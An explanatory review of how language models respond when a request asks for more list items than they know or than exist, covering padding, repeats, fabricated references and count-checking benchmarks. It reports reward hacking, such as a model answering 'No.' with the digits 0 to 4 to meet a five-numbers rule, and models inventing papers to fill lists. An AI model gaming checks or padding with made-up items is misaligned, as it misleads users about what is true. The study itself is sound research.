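# When a request asks for more items than the model knows

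## What happens when a request asks for more items than there are

People often ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a specific number of items, such as three causes of a war or five action items from a meeting. Software sends such requests too, for instance when a company runs thousands of emails through a model and stores the lists it returns. People usually choose the number before they know how many items there are, and sometimes it is too high.

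A student asks a model with no search tool for ten papers on how street lighting affects moths. At least ten such papers exist, but the model knows only six. The number of items requested is *k* (10 in this example), the number of true items that exist or that a supplied source holds is *n* (at least 10), and the number the model knows is *m* (6). The shortfall is the gap between *k* and the number of items the model can truthfully give, which here is four papers. The model keeps no list of papers, so "knows" is used loosely to mean that it can produce an item correctly. Some items are half known, with the right author and the wrong year.

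### Four cases

In the moth example, the model's knowledge sets the limit, and *m* < *k* ≤ *n*. A model trained on more text about moths could fill the list, and so could the same model with a search engine.

Sometimes fewer items exist than the request asks for, so *n* < *k*. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes prompts of this kind. One begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", but the rings have only five. Another introduces a list of 25 manga by an artist who does not exist, so *n* is zero.

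A supplied document can also limit how many items there are. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) includes an example in which a short office email about legal costs contains one request, but the instruction is to return at least three. Only requests in the email count, so *n* is 1. Because the model has the whole source, gaps in its memory matter much less, though it can still overlook an item.

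When a request is for ideas, no fact limits how many there can be. One sample prompt in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) asks for a funny name for a new time zone, and the sample answer offers "Timey-Wimey 5:28" and then several more. A list of fifty would get worse toward the end, but none of the names would be false, so padding, in the sense of filling a shortfall with false items, cannot happen.

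There is no sharp line between these cases. "Ten reasons why Rome fell" lies somewhere between fact and idea, and whether ten moth papers exist depends on how strictly one reads the subject. The student often cannot tell which case applies, and the model may not be able to either, since it might recall only six papers whether six exist or sixty.

### What can fill the gap

The table lists the possible outcomes. "Unaided" means with only the request and the answer in view.

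| Outcome | Example | What a reader can tell unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items | Four moth papers that nobody wrote, with plausible authors and journals | Usually nothing |
| Grounded padding | Real sentences from the email that ask for nothing, entered as requests | Crude cases only; a plausible sentence requires rereading the email |
| Repeats | The second paper again as the eighth | Exact repeats at once, reworded ones with some care |
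| Silent short list | Six papers and no comment | That four are missing, but not why |
| Short list with a shortfall notice | Six papers and a sentence explaining that the model knows no more | That the list is short, and the stated reason |
| Refusal of the whole request | No papers | That the model declined, but not that it knew six |

Padding includes invented items, grounded padding, and real papers that do not fit, such as a study of moth pheromones that has nothing to do with lighting. Looking up the title only confirms that the paper exists, so the student has to read the abstract to see the problem. Ivgi and colleagues make a related point about repeats, which look worse than inventions but do less harm because readers notice them.

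Grounded padding is especially hard for automatic checks to catch. A common check tests whether each entry occurs in the source document. In Barali and Paudel's example, the model returned three entries that would all pass this test: the email's one request, a sentence saying that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

One could instead compare the length of the list with *n*, the number of true items. A list over-counts when it has more than *n* entries, leaving out exact repeats and placeholders such as "N/A". This works for the email and the Olympic rings. It fails for the moth papers, because ten entries do not exceed an *n* of ten or more, even when four of them are made up. Somebody has to check those entries one by one.

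A model may also combine these outcomes, for example by listing the six papers it knows, inventing two more, and adding that the list is incomplete. Barali and Paudel class a list that has too many items as padded even if it includes such a remark. That seems right, since readers still can't tell which entries to distrust.

### Where the number comes from

Most obviously, the number appears in the wording of the request, and different wordings permit different things. "Up to ten" literally allows six, "exactly ten" does not, and "the top ten" implies that there are at least ten to rank. Models follow these differences less closely than the literal meanings suggest, since Barali and Paudel measured some over-counting with "up to" as well.

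Even without an instruction, a numbered template can indicate how many items to list. The Olympic prompt is a heading for a list of 25 colours, followed by "1." on a new line for the model to continue. A form with five blank numbered lines works in much the same way.

In software, the number of items is often set in a data format. Programs that call a model often request the answer as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and attach a schema that defines the permitted structure. The schema keyword `minItems` sets the smallest number of entries a list may have. The developer can show the schema to the model or have it enforced by the decoder, the software that selects each next piece of text. With enforcement, the model can't end the list early and can only choose what goes into the remaining slots. Of 9,542 real-world schemas that Barali and Paudel examined, 7.7% set a minimum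 of at least one for a list of strings or objects, and 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. Even a minimum of one is too high when a document contains no such items.

House style is the least visible source. For example, a newsletter always runs five takeaways, or a firm wants three action items at the end of every meeting summary. Operators often put such rules in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. As with a schema, somebody wrote the rule before seeing any of the documents it would apply to.

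### Why a stated number pulls on the model

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, where most lists have the number of items given in their headings. An author who plans a list called "Ten papers on moths and light" but finds only six will change the heading before publishing. Lists with a heading of ten that end at six with an explanation must therefore be rare, so after the sixth entry the most likely continuation is a seventh. This argument is based on how the training works, and it would apply even to a model that nobody had taught to follow instructions.

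Developers then explicitly reward models for reaching the requested count. The precedent is IFEval, a test that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as "exactly {N} bullet points" or at least *N* highlighted sections. The program counts the bullets but can't check whether their contents are true. If a prompt asks for ten bullets, a response with six fails, even if it explains the shortfall. A lenient version of the score checks the response again with its opening and closing lines removed, but a response with six bullets still fails.

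Current models score near the maximum on IFEval, and harder tests of the same design have followed. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, with 58 new rules. Several require a minimum count, such as mentioning at least *N* different person names or including at least ten palindromes. If a question about a quarrel between two people comes with a rule requiring five names, the easiest way to pass is to bring in three people who had no part in it. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, wrote in May that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had adopted it because developers care a great deal about instruction following. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still lists the test, though the firm now reports it outside its main index. In November, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took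 its program-checked rules from IFBench and spread them over conversations of four to ten user turns.

These tests also leave out most of the situations in which falling short would be right. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid any where a model could answer the question or follow the rule but not both. Xu and colleagues keep a task only if at least one of up to eight answers from a strong model passes every check. This filter removes rules whose form the strong model cannot satisfy, but it would not remove a count that a model can reach by padding, because the program checks only form. One exception is *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, which includes 100 items whose requirements conflict. A model gets credit on these for stating explicitly that it cannot meet all the requirements.

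The same programs supply the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training adjusts it toward those that score well. The recipe for *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) runs IFEval's checker on each answer and gives a reward of 1 if the answer follows every instruction and 0 otherwise. Its example is a request for stress-management tips with at least three bullet points. *Rufus-Air* (2026) likewise gives a positive reward only when an answer meets every condition. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a public training set of 56,339 prompts, all with rules from IFEval's 25 types. If the rule is ten bullet points, a 0-or-1 reward of this kind gives 0 to a list of six real papers and 1 to the same list with four invented papers added.

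*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a request had an added rule that the answer include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained the matter well without the rule, but with it returned "No." and the digits 0 to 4, and the checker gave this answer full credit. Pyatkin and colleagues had already warned that training with their reward leads models to put the rule ahead of the task, and had proposed adding a second reward for the answer's general quality.

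This explanation has a gap. Nearly all of these rules concern form, and none rewards a model simply for naming ten papers. A habit learned on bullet points could plausibly carry over to lists of facts, but that is an inference.

### Measuring a list

A grader scores the student's list by comparing it with a reference set, the list of correct items. Suppose the reference set holds ten moth papers. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that are listed. If the model stops after six correct papers, its precision is 6/6, or 1, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. If it adds four invented papers, recall stays at 0.6 and precision falls to 0.6.

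F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low unless both are high. The short list scores 0.75 and the padded one 0.6.

These figures depend on the reference set. If it held forty papers, even a perfect list of ten would have a recall of 0.25. The reference set may also be incomplete. Ivgi and colleagues note that one of their answer sets, for manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, omits his *Spider-Man: The Manga*, so a model that named it would appear to have made it up.

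Item confidence is the probability that a given item is correct, and calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct items. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to each of the six papers it knows and 0.1 to each of four guesses. It is well calibrated if, over many such lists, about 95% of the first group and 10% of the second are real papers on the subject. The expected number of correct items is 6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.1. Calibration alone does not make the numbers useful. A model that gave 0.61 to all ten items would also be calibrated, since 61% of them would be correct on average, but a reader couldn't tell from its figures which four to drop.

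A program that can estimate its confidence can withhold answers it is unsure of. *DeepTag* (2018), which assigns diagnoses to clinical notes, scores its confidence in its whole output for a note and can withhold that output. With partial abstention, a program gives the items it knows and withholds the rest. *Reliable Multilabel Classification* (Nguyen and Hüllermeier, 2019) develops this idea for programs that attach several labels to one object. It assumes that a correct entry is better than an abstention and that an abstention is better than an error. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount *c* between 0 and 1 for each abstention.

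On the student's list, an item with confidence *p* has an expected penalty of 1 − *p* if the model includes it and *c* if the model leaves it out. Including the item is better when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the model keeps the six papers it knows and drops the four guesses. With *c* at 1, the penalty for an omission is the same as for an error, so the model loses nothing by guessing.

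## Lists recalled from memory

In 2024, Ivgi and colleagues published the most direct test of what a model does when asked to list more items than exist. The models they tested are far weaker than today's, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

The study began with nearly 300 trivia questions, some of them suggested by ChatGPT, and kept 95. Each question had to have a complete set of short answers, including some that any graduate student could give, and none had more than 15 answers. The prompt turned each question into a heading for a list of 25 items, like the one about the Olympic rings, so every list had at least ten more places than correct answers.

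The models came from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all of which have freely available weights. The Pythia models came in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most of the models tested were base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. A base model rarely ends a text by itself, so the researchers also treated a change of topic as the end of the list.

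A program then labelled each entry as correct, repeated or hallucinated. Any new entry that matched none of the answers counted as hallucinated. In one example, a model continued the heading "The following 25 planets are in our solar system" with the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, and then twelve repeats of the last four. The five entries labelled hallucinated are real bodies that astronomers once counted as planets. Since the label covers real items that do not fit as well as made-up ones, "wrong entries" is a safer name for the group.

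### Correct, then wrong, then repeated

The planets list follows the order that Ivgi and colleagues found almost everywhere. A model gave the correct items it could produce, then wrong ones, and then repeated itself. One exception was a list of halogens that began with caesium and neon, neither of which is a halogen, before it reached fluorine.

To measure the order, the researchers gave each entry a value *f*: 3 for correct, 2 for hallucinated and 1 for repeated. For a list of *L* entries, the score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the value stays the same or falls:

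ShiftScore = (1 / (*L* − 1)) × Σ [*f*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *f*ᵢ], summed over *i* from 1 to *L* − 1

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The value never rises across the 24 neighbouring pairs in the planets list, so the list scores 1. The same 25 labels in random order would average about 0.67.

The researchers compared the real lists with shuffled ones, averaging 1,000 shuffles of each list. They used a Mann–Whitney U-test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸ for every model and question set they tested, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

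The paper prints the inequality as ≥, which would favour lists in the opposite order. This is probably a misprint. With ≥, the planets list would still score 22/24, or 0.92, because entries with the same label sit together. If the researchers' code also used ≥, the test shows that labels cluster but not which label comes first. The evidence for the order would then be their plots of individual lists, where it is easy to see.

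Part of the order is also unavoidable, since a repeat can't come before the item it repeats. But correct items don't have to come before wrong ones, so their tendency to do so is the useful part of the finding. In these models, items near the end of an overlong list were much less reliable than those near the beginning.

### Better models repeated less and made more errors

Larger Pythia models gave more correct entries than smaller ones, but also more wrong entries and fewer repeats. The same change happened during training. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mostly repeated itself after training on 2 to 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then gave more correct and more wrong entries as training continued. Instruction-tuned versions, which had further training in following requests, repeated less and made more errors than their base models, although they ended their lists early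 more often.

For a reader this is a mixed improvement, since repeats are much easier to notice than wrong entries.

Sampling had a similar effect. Most of the tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Raising the temperature makes the program pick less likely tokens more often. With Pythia's largest model, higher temperatures broke up the repetitive loops, but wrong entries replaced them and the number of correct items fell. The researchers suggest that random choices sometimes skipped a correct item to which the model gave a low probability.

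They also tried three ways of letting the models stop:

- They took the number out of the heading, leaving "The following colors are in the Olympic rings:". Larger models still gave more wrong entries than smaller ones, and they hardly ever stopped by changing topic.
- They told instruction-tuned models to complete the list "with facts you are sure of" and to stop when they could recall no more. All of these models went on giving wrong entries. Some stopped slightly more often, but others filled in more of the list and so added errors.
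- They showed base models three short lists that ended when the true items ran out, such as the two moons of Mars, each under a heading that still promised 25. Pythia and OLMo hardly changed. Llama 2 often stopped early, and Llama 3, which the researchers tested at up to 70 billion parameters, did so even more.

One small Pythia model also changed topic remarkably often, but its output suggests that it had not learned the lesson. It nearly always wrote a list of five items, often with repeats, and then wrote the same list again and again. The last of the three sample lists also had five items, so the model may have copied its length.

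### Artists who do not exist

The researchers also took 100 questions based on Wikipedia and replaced the subject of each with a made-up name. One prompt, for example, was a heading for a list of 25 manga by a nonexistent artist. No model declined to answer. About 15% of the entries from Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters were new titles, compared with more than 30% from larger Pythia models, and repeats fell as before.

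*PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on nonexistent concepts, found that models behave in much the same way with these concepts as with real ones that are rare in their training data. A student who asks about an obscure but real artist may therefore get a list similar to one a model would give for an artist who doesn't exist.

Newer models still accept false premises of this kind in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 prompts, some of which asked for code that uses a nonexistent software package. Ten of the twelve prompts about made-up packages from npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries, fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Stronger models hedged more often, but the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in results and the choice of model only 15%. Because these prompts ask for working code rather than a list, they don't measure how many entries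 a current model would write when given a false premise.

### Missing knowledge or obedience to the number

A model may add a sixth colour to the Olympic rings because the heading specified 25, or because nothing in the model marks the list of five as complete. Ivgi and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't vary the number, say between 5, 10 and 25, or independently measure what each model knew.

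Removing the number did not eliminate the wrong entries, so the number can't be their only cause. The sample lists taught Llama 2 and Llama 3 nothing about trivia, yet both stopped earlier, so some of their padding must have come from treating the heading as binding or from having no example of how a list might end.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied the amount requested by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. They checked each stated fact against Wikipedia and, where necessary, Google. About 94.5% of the facts were correct at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500 words.

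To test whether early errors lead to later ones, Zhao and colleagues changed a detail in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and let the model continue. The rest of the text was about as accurate with the false detail (91.2%) as without it (90.8%). Having already written a lot of text did not by itself reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several, so they concluded that the model was using up its more reliable facts.

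That supports the missing-knowledge explanation, but the decline is gentle. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, nearly 90% of the facts in the extra 400 words were still correct. Most people with a biography have more than 500 words' worth of true facts about them, so GPT-4o was drawing on less familiar facts rather than running out of true ones. A list of the colours of the Olympic rings, by contrast, has no less familiar items to add.

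A model can also fail to produce something it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimated that Gemini 3 Pro had encoded about 98% of the facts in its test. The model could recall only 72% of them directly, and 87% when allowed to reason before answering. The number of items a model "knows", *m*, therefore depends partly on how one asks, and a wrong entry on a list does not prove that the model had run out of correct ones.

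In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can tell when it has listed everything it knows. They trained small models on one to eight diary entries by each of thousands of fictitious people, then asked for all of one person's entries without saying how many there were. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right entries. The smaller models stopped after what looked like a random number of entries, but models that were large enough and had enough training data learned to stop in the right place. Recalling all the entries of a person who had eight was no harder than recalling the entry of a person who had one.

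Pythia was among the families that succeeded, at sizes of up to 2.8 billion parameters, although it had padded freely in the trivia test. The most obvious difference is practice: Prato and colleagues included 90% of their questions in the training data with complete answers, so the models saw thousands of lists that stopped when there were no more facts to add. The padding in the trivia test was therefore not inevitable for models this small. It is still unclear how well the skill would transfer to real knowledge, which is scattered over millions of documents, when a heading promises more items than the model knows.

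### Repeats in very long lists

The repeats in the trivia test came after the true items had run out. In very long lists, repeats also appear when plenty of items remain.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, examined the internal workings of models as they answered questions such as which cities are in a given country. At each step, the model raised the likelihood of all the answers it could recall, then lowered the likelihood of those it had already given. If the model repeats an answer, either it failed to lower that answer's likelihood enough or no other candidate was likely enough to be chosen.

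*Attention Overflow* (Sileo, 2024) tested the limits of the second operation. Sileo gave models a shuffled list with one element missing, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 8 without the 2, and asked for the missing one. He also gave them long lists of films that a person had watched and asked for another. Any answer already on the list counted as a mistake. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, mostly did well on number lists with fewer than 128 elements. Beyond 256, all of them repeated listed elements much more often. Sileo reports that the problem starts at around 100 items.

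The missing number was never obscure, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these repeats. Sileo speculates that the model has to compare each candidate with every listed item at once, and has too few layers to do this for a long list. This fits another of his results. When he named an element and asked Llama 3 8B whether it was on the list, the model was right about 75% of the time on lists of up to about a thousand items, so checking a given item was easier than avoiding it unprompted. Extra training on short number lists helped with similar lists, but not with longer ones or other subjects.

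Sileo's tests supply the long list in the prompt, but he mentions that models also repeat items when they write the list themselves. When asked for 200 films released in 2022, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated many of them. A list of ten papers is far too short for this problem to arise. In longer lists, a program can delete exact repeats and ask again, though it has to ask more times as repeats become more common.

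### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the trivia test on models from 2025 or 2026. Even the December 2025 version of Sileo's paper describes the limit for "mid-2024 flagship" models.

The closest evidence is in an appendix to *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a paper on a search system that generates web addresses directly. For comparison, the researchers asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to give ten addresses from memory for each of 5,000 searches by people trying to reach a particular page. Depending on the model, only 38% to 61% of the addresses appeared in a collection of 349 million that users had clicked on.

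An address outside the collection may still be real, so these figures don't measure how often models invent addresses. The test also can't measure how often current models give fewer addresses than requested, because the researchers reran any search for which a model returned fewer than ten valid ones. Rerunning makes sense when comparing search systems, but it discards the answers in which a model stopped early instead of padding the list.

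Other recent tests don't specify how many items to list. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) asks questions that have several correct answers and checks whether a model recalls all of them. It counts a response with any incorrect answer as a failure, so a complete list with one wrong addition gets the same result as a list with no correct answers. The effect of requesting a specific number of items on current models' factual lists is therefore largely unmeasured.

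### People who have to fill every slot

Psychologists have long studied the same situation in people. In a forced-recall experiment, participants must give a fixed number of answers, guessing when they can't remember. In free recall, they may stop or leave blanks.

Pushing people to recall more words from a list than they offer freely adds few correct ones. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, cite experiments that Roediger and Payne published in 1985, in which this pressure did not increase the number of correct items and most of the additional items were errors. Erdelyi, Finks and Feigin-Pfau later reported that pressure to guess could raise correct recall. Roediger, Srinivas and Waddill (1989), in *How Much Does Guessing Influence Recall?*, replied that even large changes in the instructions had produced only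 small gains, though they noted that the effect was larger a week after learning than immediately after.

Koriat and Goldsmith found a clearer benefit in their own experiment. They gave students 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor. The recall group first had to answer every question and say how confident they were. They then took the test again for money and could leave blanks. Under the moderate terms, a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and under the strict terms it cost ten times as much. The table converts the average percentages into approximate numbers of questions.

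| Recall condition | Correct | Wrong | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question required an answer | 28 | 32 | 0 |
| Blanks allowed, moderate penalty | 23 | 7 | 30 |
| Blanks allowed, strict penalty | 23 | 3 | 34 |

Compared with the moderate condition, forcing yielded about five more correct answers, so it can bring out some real knowledge, but it also yielded about 25 more wrong ones. The results may differ from those for word lists because the cues differ. A question about a Roman emperor gives the student a specific cue for a half-remembered answer, while an empty line at the end of a word list gives none. A request for ten papers is more like the word list, since the only cue for the seventh paper is the same topic that cued the first six.

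The students were also good at choosing which answers to withhold. Across the recall and multiple-choice groups, their average confidence was 0.89 for the answers they kept and 0.29 for those they withheld, and in both groups more confident answers were more likely to be correct. Ivgi and colleagues gave models a similar option by telling them to list only facts "you are sure of", but the models still gave wrong entries. Permission to leave blanks helps only if confidence is related to correctness. When Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence was unrelated to correctness, withholding answers lost some correct ones and did not change accuracy.

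## Lists of references

Researchers have tested lists of academic references far more than any other kind of factual list. People usually ask for a specific number of references, like the student who wanted ten papers on moths, and every entry gives the authors, year, title and journal or publisher. Public databases hold records of most published papers, so a program can look up thousands of entries one at a time. It can check whether the eighth paper on a list exists without having a complete list of papers on the subject.

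As a result, these studies measure precision but rarely measure recall. Many also check only whether a paper exists, not whether it is on the right subject.

### How a program checks a reference

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe a typical checker. It splits a reference into its parts, searches two databases (Crossref and Semantic Scholar) and gives each record it finds a score:

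*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the match in year and *v* the similarity of the venues (journals or conferences). Each ranges from 0 to 1, and a year that is off by one scores 0.5. The program labels a reference "existing" if its best score is at least 0.85, "fabricated" if the best score is below 0.60 or there is no record, and "unresolved" otherwise.

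Suppose a model gives the exact title and journal of a real paper. If the authors are also right but the year is off by one, the reference scores 0.925 and passes. If the year is right but the authors are all wrong, it scores 0.80 and remains unresolved.

Studies disagree about whether that second reference is a real paper cited badly or a fabrication that uses a real title. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) counts a wrong year or venue as an error, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. The checker in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares only titles, so it would accept both. The choice matters because models often get the authors wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a reference identified a real paper, the author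 list was correct only 52% of the time. Usually the first author was right and the model had made up the others.

Checkers also make mistakes. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 of their program's labels by hand. Of the 32 references labelled existing, 31 were real, and of the 33 labelled fabricated, 29 were fabricated. Of the 35 labelled unresolved, 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and the researchers couldn't settle the other 15.

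A good checker mostly errs by failing to confirm real papers. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) compared its checker with 301 human ratings. The checker disagreed with 17, each time because it had missed a real paper that the model had cited with at least one wrong detail. Gaps in the databases cause the same kind of error. For example, academic indexes don't cover US court decisions, so Naboulsi looked those up in a legal database and treated any unmatched case as unverifiable.

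The damage from a checker's errors depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose one reference in a thousand is fabricated, and a checker catches it but also wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. About 20 of every 21 flagged references are then real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about language models, had a similar problem. Its first version reported a fabrication rate of 17%, which turned out to come from how its program extracted and classified the citations. The corrected rate is about 0.14%. The same errors do less harm in lists that models write from memory, where often a third or more of the entries are invented.

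### Five or eight references on request

Zhao, Tang and Qian gave four models 144 questions about the evidence for various claims, in areas from medicine to the humanities. Each model had to write a paragraph and a list of references without a search tool. The researchers used five versions of the prompt:

- The plain version asked for exactly five references.
- The recent-years version also asked for five, all from a set period, typically the five years up to 2025.
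- The survey version asked for an overview of related work in three or four categories, with exactly eight references.
- The non-disclosure version asked for five and told the model not to claim access to its training documents.
- The combined version applied all three constraints and asked for eight.

The models returned 17,443 references, 98% of the 17,856 requested. The table gives the share that the checker confirmed, with the average number of references per answer in brackets.

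| Model | Plain (5) | Recent years (5) | Survey (8) | Non-disclosure (5) | Combined (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% (5.0) | 11.9% (5.0) | 47.5% (8.0) | 34.9% (4.9) | 10.6% (7.6) |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% (5.0) | 1.9% (5.0) | 20.3% (7.6) | 17.5% (5.0) | 0.5% (7.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% (5.0) | 1.1% (5.0) | 3.8% (8.0) | 4.5% (5.0) | 0.8% (8.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% (5.0) | 1.4% (5.0) | 2.0% (7.3) | 7.8% (5.0) | 0.1% (7.6) |

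The length of a list was therefore almost no guide to its quality. With the combined prompt, Qwen gave about 1,090 references, and the checker confirmed one. At most 2.7% of the models' references fell outside the requested period, but a model can easily supply a suitable year for a paper that doesn't exist.

These shares are somewhat too low, since a few of the unresolved references were real. If the hand-checked sample is representative, Qwen's 0.1% should be about 6%, and Claude Sonnet's best result about 52%. The researchers found that this correction didn't change the direction of any effect.

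The results in the survey column don't fit well with the idea that asking for more references makes the answers worse. Claude Sonnet did better when asked for eight references than for five. Multiplying the confirmed share by the length of the list gives 1.9 confirmed papers per answer for five references and 3.8 for eight. If it had known only two papers per question, the three extra references could only have been padding. GPT-4o also gave slightly more confirmed papers per answer when asked for eight, while the two smaller models gave fewer.

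So asking for more references doesn't necessarily hurt the results if the model knows more papers. But the survey prompt also changed the task. An overview of a field calls for its best-known papers, which a model is most likely to remember, and nobody tested Claude Sonnet with the plain prompt and eight references.

The plain and recent-years prompts make a better comparison because both asked for five references. Restricting the dates cut Claude Sonnet's confirmed share by more than two-thirds and GPT-4o's by more than nine-tenths. The models knew fewer papers that fitted the restriction. Asking for a number of references seems to do harm when it exceeds what the model can supply for that request, and five was already too many for most of these requests.

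### Ten references on famous and obscure topics

Smith and colleagues tested the effect of how many works exist on a topic more systematically, asking 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex database, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The prompt asked for the list with "No commentary, questions, or explanations", so a model could not follow it and also say that its list was short.

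The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references, again 98%. Only two of the 912 lists were empty, one because GPT-5 Nano refused to list references on biometric voter registration. The smallest models left out most of the other missing references.

The researchers scored each reference from 0 to 1 by multiplying a measure of how well its details matched a real work by a measure of its relevance to the topic. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

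quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the model's number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural dropout. For one with 8 billion, it gives 0.26 and 0.04. The formula explains about 60% of the variation, so it is only a rough guide. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average quality of the 38 models, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout.

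Every request was for ten references, so the number requested can't explain the difference between topics. The study doesn't show exactly what explains it. The researchers had no access to the training data and used the count of published works as a stand-in. Naming ten relevant works is also harder when there are only 32 to choose from, however well a model remembers them.

The real papers that models named were mostly famous. The median for Llama 3.1 8B was about 2,400 citations, compared with about 800 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models apparently recall more of the less familiar papers before they start inventing references. The smallest ones soon ran out. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B listed an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

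Other studies find the same pattern. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment on mental health by Linardon and colleagues. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Xu, Qiu and colleagues tested 40 fields of computer science and found average fabrication rates from 29% in language processing to 80% in digital libraries.

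They also found that 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Part of that gap may come from the dates models give invented papers. But the gap also fits the sharp drop that Zhao, Tang and Qian saw when they asked for recent work.

### Whether a larger number makes things worse

To test the effect of list length directly, Xu, Qiu and colleagues varied only the number of references they requested from 13 models, mostly from 2025. They asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 at a time and repeated the shorter requests more often, so that each setting would produce 120 references. In the prompt, they stated the exact number three times, prohibited an empty list and told the model to give "no explanations, no additional text, no apologies", so an honest short answer would have broken the rules.

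Half of the 331,809 references that the researchers could extract were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The number of references requested had no consistent effect on that share, and the researchers concluded that the models' knowledge was the real limit.

A flat result is roughly what one would expect if the number of papers a model remembers matters most. A model that remembers hundreds of papers in a field can give 30 as easily as 10, while one that remembers three is already inventing most of a list of ten. The rate of invented references should climb steeply only when a model's knowledge runs out between 10 and 30, and a comparison across 40 fields could easily miss those cases. The study is good evidence against a general penalty for longer lists, but it doesn't show that the number requested never matters.

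Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, seem to disagree. In 36 documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. That is too few documents to outweigh the larger study on whether 30 references are worse than 10. But the two studies may not conflict, because Xu, Qiu and colleagues always demanded references, while Davis and Mahmoud varied how strict the demand was.

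Naboulsi tested the effect of demanding references in a much larger experiment. It used 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training, and 900 questions about court cases and scientific or medical papers. A third of the questions had no correct reference. Post-trained models, which have had further training after learning to predict text, gave at least one fabricated reference in about 34% of answers when the prompt contained only the question, and in 74% when it also included a request for at least two academic citations.

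Prompting for a longer answer without mentioning citations produced 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. The base models rarely gave any references, and most of these models fabricated fewer when prompted for citations.

Asking for only two references made a large difference, partly because the request increased the number of references per answer, and each one is another chance to fabricate. Adjusting for that number made the contrast between post-trained and base models much smaller but did not remove it. The experiment did not include requests for one reference or for five, so it measures the effect of requiring citations at all and cannot show the effect of requiring more of them.

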